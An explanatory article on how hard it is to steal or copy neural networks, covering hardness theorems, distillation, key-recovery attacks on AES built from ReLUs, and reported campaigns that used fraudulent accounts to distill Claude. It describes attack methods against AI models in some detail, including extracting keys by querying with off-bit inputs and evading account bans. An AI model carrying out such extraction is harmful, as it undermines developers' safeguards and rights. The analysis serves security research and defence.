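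In the talk *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Adi Shamir recounts repeated failed attempts to train networks to compute AES, the standard block cipher, from its inputs and outputs. The networks memorized the training pairs but could not encrypt new inputs. Shoshani and Shamir explain a similar failure on large parities. A randomly weighted threshold unit has almost no correlation with such a parity, and for 100 bits the average squared correlation is below 10^−10. The gradient is therefore tiny for nearly all weights, and training with small random perturbations amounts to a random walk.

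A useful classifier also does not meet the definition of a PRF on the inputs it was made for. Suppose it labels 95% of photographs correctly, and someone else's classifier labels 90% correctly. Both are right on at least 85% of them, so they agree at least that often. With two possible labels, a random function would agree with the second classifier only half the time.

The theorems also measure error on inputs such as Gaussian noise or random bits. An image classifier that is impossible to copy on Gaussian noise, which looks like static, could still be easy to copy on photographs, and most thieves would care only about photographs.

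### Repeating the training

The owner found the network by running a practical training procedure on data. An attacker with similar inputs can get labels for them from the server and run much the same procedure. This is called distillation, and the original and the copy are called the teacher and the student. The attacker has some advantages over the owner, because the labels come from a function that a network is known to compute, and the server may return probabilities, which carry more information than ordinary labels.

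This is a good reason to expect many trained models to be copyable, but it is not a proof, and it has several gaps:

- **Private data.** An attacker who has never seen a hospital's records may not know which inputs to send. The answers reveal the model's behaviour only on the kinds of input the attacker thinks of.
- **Hidden steps.** The owner may have trained the model on complete reasoning traces while selling only final answers. Some functions are easy to learn from traces and hard to learn from answers, so the same procedure could work for the owner and fail for the attacker.
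- **Scale.** If the original training took months on thousands of chips, repeating it is no bargain. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the cost of distillation at a fraction of the cost of independent development, but adds that distillation on a large scale still requires advanced chips.
- **Agreement.** Training can give the attacker an equally accurate model that makes different mistakes. Two classifiers that are each right on 60% of inputs may disagree on as many as 80%.

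### Two theorems about random weights

Two results about networks with random weights support opposite conclusions about how hard such networks are to steal, largely because of when the inputs are chosen. Theorems about typical networks therefore don't give a single answer, even though they might seem more relevant to trained models than theorems about the worst case.

*Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) proves that, for any fixed number of layers and any fixed error, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn most sufficiently wide networks from random examples. The networks have random weights set by Xavier initialization, a standard way to set weights before training. Each weight is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m, where m is the number of values entering the layer. The inputs may follow any distribution on a sphere,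 as long as it is chosen without seeing the weights.

For any given input, the random weights make the value entering each hidden unit roughly Gaussian. The proof can therefore replace the activation function at every unit with a polynomial that approximates it well on Gaussian values. This turns the whole network into a polynomial whose degree does not depend on the number of inputs. A polynomial of fixed degree k in d variables has on the order of d^k terms, and a learner can fit their coefficients in polynomial time. Training a ReLU network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent also works.

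This guarantee is asymptotic and almost uninformative for networks of realistic size. For one hidden layer of ReLUs, scaled so that typical outputs have size about 1, the bound on the degree k for an error of 0.1 is about 3.9 million. With d = 1,000 inputs, d^k has more than 11 million digits. The actual running time could be far lower, but that does not follow from the theorem.

Hardness theorems show that every polynomial-time attack eventually fails as the networks grow, but they don't specify at what size. To claim that a particular network is secure, its owner would need an estimate of how much computation the best attack would need at that size, as cryptographers have for AES.

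In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, Daniely and Vardi (2020) let the adversary choose the input distribution after seeing the weights. Their networks have n inputs and one hidden layer of about (log n)² ReLUs. The network adds up the ReLUs' outputs and clips the sum to between 0 and 1. The hidden weights are random, for instance Gaussian, uniform on an interval, or equally likely to be r and −r. If large random logic puzzles of a certain kind are hard to refute, no efficient learner can reach a mean squared error of 1/10 on most of these networks under every input distribution. Under the same assumption, no property shared by at least 90% of the random weight matrices is enough to make learning easy.

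When a random network has fewer hidden units than input coordinates, its Gaussian weight vectors are linearly independent, so for any list of values at the hidden units, some input produces it. An adversary who chooses the inputs after seeing the weights can therefore make the random network imitate a hard network on those inputs.

These networks are still easy to copy for an attacker who chooses the queries and receives exact outputs. They have no biases, so halving the input halves the sum of the ReLUs. The attacker can shrink each query until the clipping has no effect, then scale the answer back up. The rescaled answers are those of an ordinary network with one hidden layer, no biases and independent weights, which the method of Milli and colleagues recovers exactly.

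Neither meaning of "random" describes trained weights. The 2023 theorem requires weights that are independent of the inputs, but training fits the weights to the data. The 2020 theorem relies on data chosen after the weights to make the network hard to learn, and nobody chooses data for a trained model that way. Xavier weights describe a network before training, when it contains nothing worth stealing. Some networks with three hidden layers stay hard to learn from Gaussian examples even after a little noise is added to their worst-case weights.

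Very deep networks may still be somewhat unpredictable because of their random initial weights. Daniely and Vardi cite proofs that statistical query algorithms cannot efficiently learn random networks whose depth grows faster than log n. A trained network might keep some of this unpredictability on inputs unlike its training data, but a thief could often ignore those inputs.

### Putting a cipher inside a network

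A developer can also put a secret key into a network on purpose. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gérault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) suggest uses such as decrypting an input, checking that an input is authorized, or hiding a backdoor. The paper first appeared in 2025 as *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks*.

The obvious way to build AES from ReLUs is insecure. AES starts by XORing each input bit x with a key bit k, and

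ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x)

gives the right result when x and k are bits. For other real numbers, it equals the distance between x and k. An attacker can therefore query x = 0.1 and x = −0.1. If k = 0, both give 0.1, so the rest of the network receives identical values and returns identical outputs. If k = 1, they give 0.9 and 1.1, and the final outputs usually differ. Repeating this for each bit reveals the whole 128-bit key. Gérault and colleagues tested an attack of this type on the full cipher, and it succeeded every time. Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, also had complete success, with 1,000 random keys.

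Gérault and colleagues found a repair that works for any cryptographic function. As Shamir explains, the network first applies

3·(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

to each input. This turns values below 1/3 into 0 and values above 2/3 into 1. If any input falls between 1/3 and 2/3, a second set of ReLUs forces the output to 0. As with the similar penalty that Chen and colleagues used, real-valued queries then reveal nothing about the key that queries on bits would not. The repair adds only a constant number of layers, plus a number of units proportional to the number of inputs and outputs.

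The security proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers do not use for real numbers. At x = 2^51, for example, standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds x − 1/3 to x − 0.25 and x − 2/3 to x − 0.75, so the formula above gives 1.5 instead of 1. *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, September 2026) recovered the first round key of the protected AES-128 network in 128 queries, using an input that the network failed to round to a bit. The paper confirmed the attack in four number formats. Forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step blocks the attack, but nobody has yet proved that the whole construction is secure in finite precision.

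### A classifier with an unpredictable 1%

Suppose a developer adds a pseudorandom function (PRF) to an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. The model returns the PRF's output on a recognizable 1% of inputs and the classifier's answer on the rest. That 1% contains too many inputs to query one by one.

If the PRF is secure, an attacker can do little better than guess inside the slice, which causes an error of 0.5% over all inputs. If the attacker's copy is also wrong on 0.2% of ordinary inputs, the total error is

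0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.7%.

Even a copy that got every answer in the slice wrong would have a total error of only about 1.2%. The class of such models is formally hard because an efficient attack must reach any error the attacker chooses, including 0.1%. But a copy with 1% error is easy to make if the ordinary classifier is easy to copy.

The slice protects the model's value only if answers inside it are worth much more than answers outside it. The table shows how much value a copy retains if it is perfect outside the slice and guesses inside it. Its guesses are right half the time when the answers are yes or no, and almost never when the answers are long.

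| Value of a correct answer in the slice, relative to one outside | Value retained, yes-or-no answers | Value retained, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 9% |

Access codes and decrypted messages can be valuable and unpredictable to anyone without the key. But whether a translation or a diagnosis is correct depends on facts that other people can also learn.

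The developer could instead make the network answer only inputs signed by a trusted party, as in Angluin and Kharitonov's signed formulas. This would stop attackers from making up their own queries, but customers could still train a copy on the answers to their ordinary, signed inputs.

### How closely students match their teachers

Distillation rarely produces an exact copy. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that a student model's predictions can differ greatly from its teacher's, even when the student has the capacity to match them perfectly. In one experiment on small colour photographs, adding synthetic images to the training set brought the student's predictions closer to the teacher's but made the student less accurate on real test images.

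*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students with the same architecture as their teachers never reached 100% agreement with them on the most likely label, although students that agreed more also tended to gain more from distillation. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's performance and how closely it matched its teacher.

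Recovering some of the target's weights before training a copy can help, but the results still depend heavily on the target. In October 2026, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues combined partial weight recovery with training on the target's labels (*Extraction meets Distillation*). Their copies of two small networks trained on synthetic data matched the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs. For two networks that sorted photographs into ten classes, the copies matched on only 56% and 58%, though this was better than distillation alone. All these experiments used inside information, including the targets' gradients and weights.

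A student model's failure to match its teacher exactly is not evidence of cryptographic hardness. When both have the same architecture, some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly, and training already found those weights once, when it produced the teacher. The mismatch matters most to an attacker who wants to find inputs that fool the teacher. A competitor who wants a capable product may not care whether the student makes the same mistakes.

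### Copying language models on a large scale

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, including over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Label-only attacks used far more queries than that to recover the weights of small deep networks, but an exchange with Claude can return pages of text instead of a single label, and distillation does not require recovering the weights.

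According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which would let it train a model by reinforcement learning without copying Claude's own answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

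Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US congressional committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect model outputs. Anthropic later gave much larger figures, attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

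In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and that distillation had substantially shortened development times and reduced training costs.

The three companies accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment about an earlier accusation in June when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology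 and noted that distillation is common across the industry.

The accusations come from commercial competitors and a rival government. The published figures count exchanges and tokens but do not measure how much the student models learned. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the figures also do not show how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector as a whole. But if the figures are right, several companies found large-scale querying worthwhile despite bans on their accounts.

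AI companies' defences against distillation do not rely on hardness theorems. Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts and repetitive prompts, checks some customers' identities more strictly, and shares warning signs with other companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers, so the answers are less useful for training.
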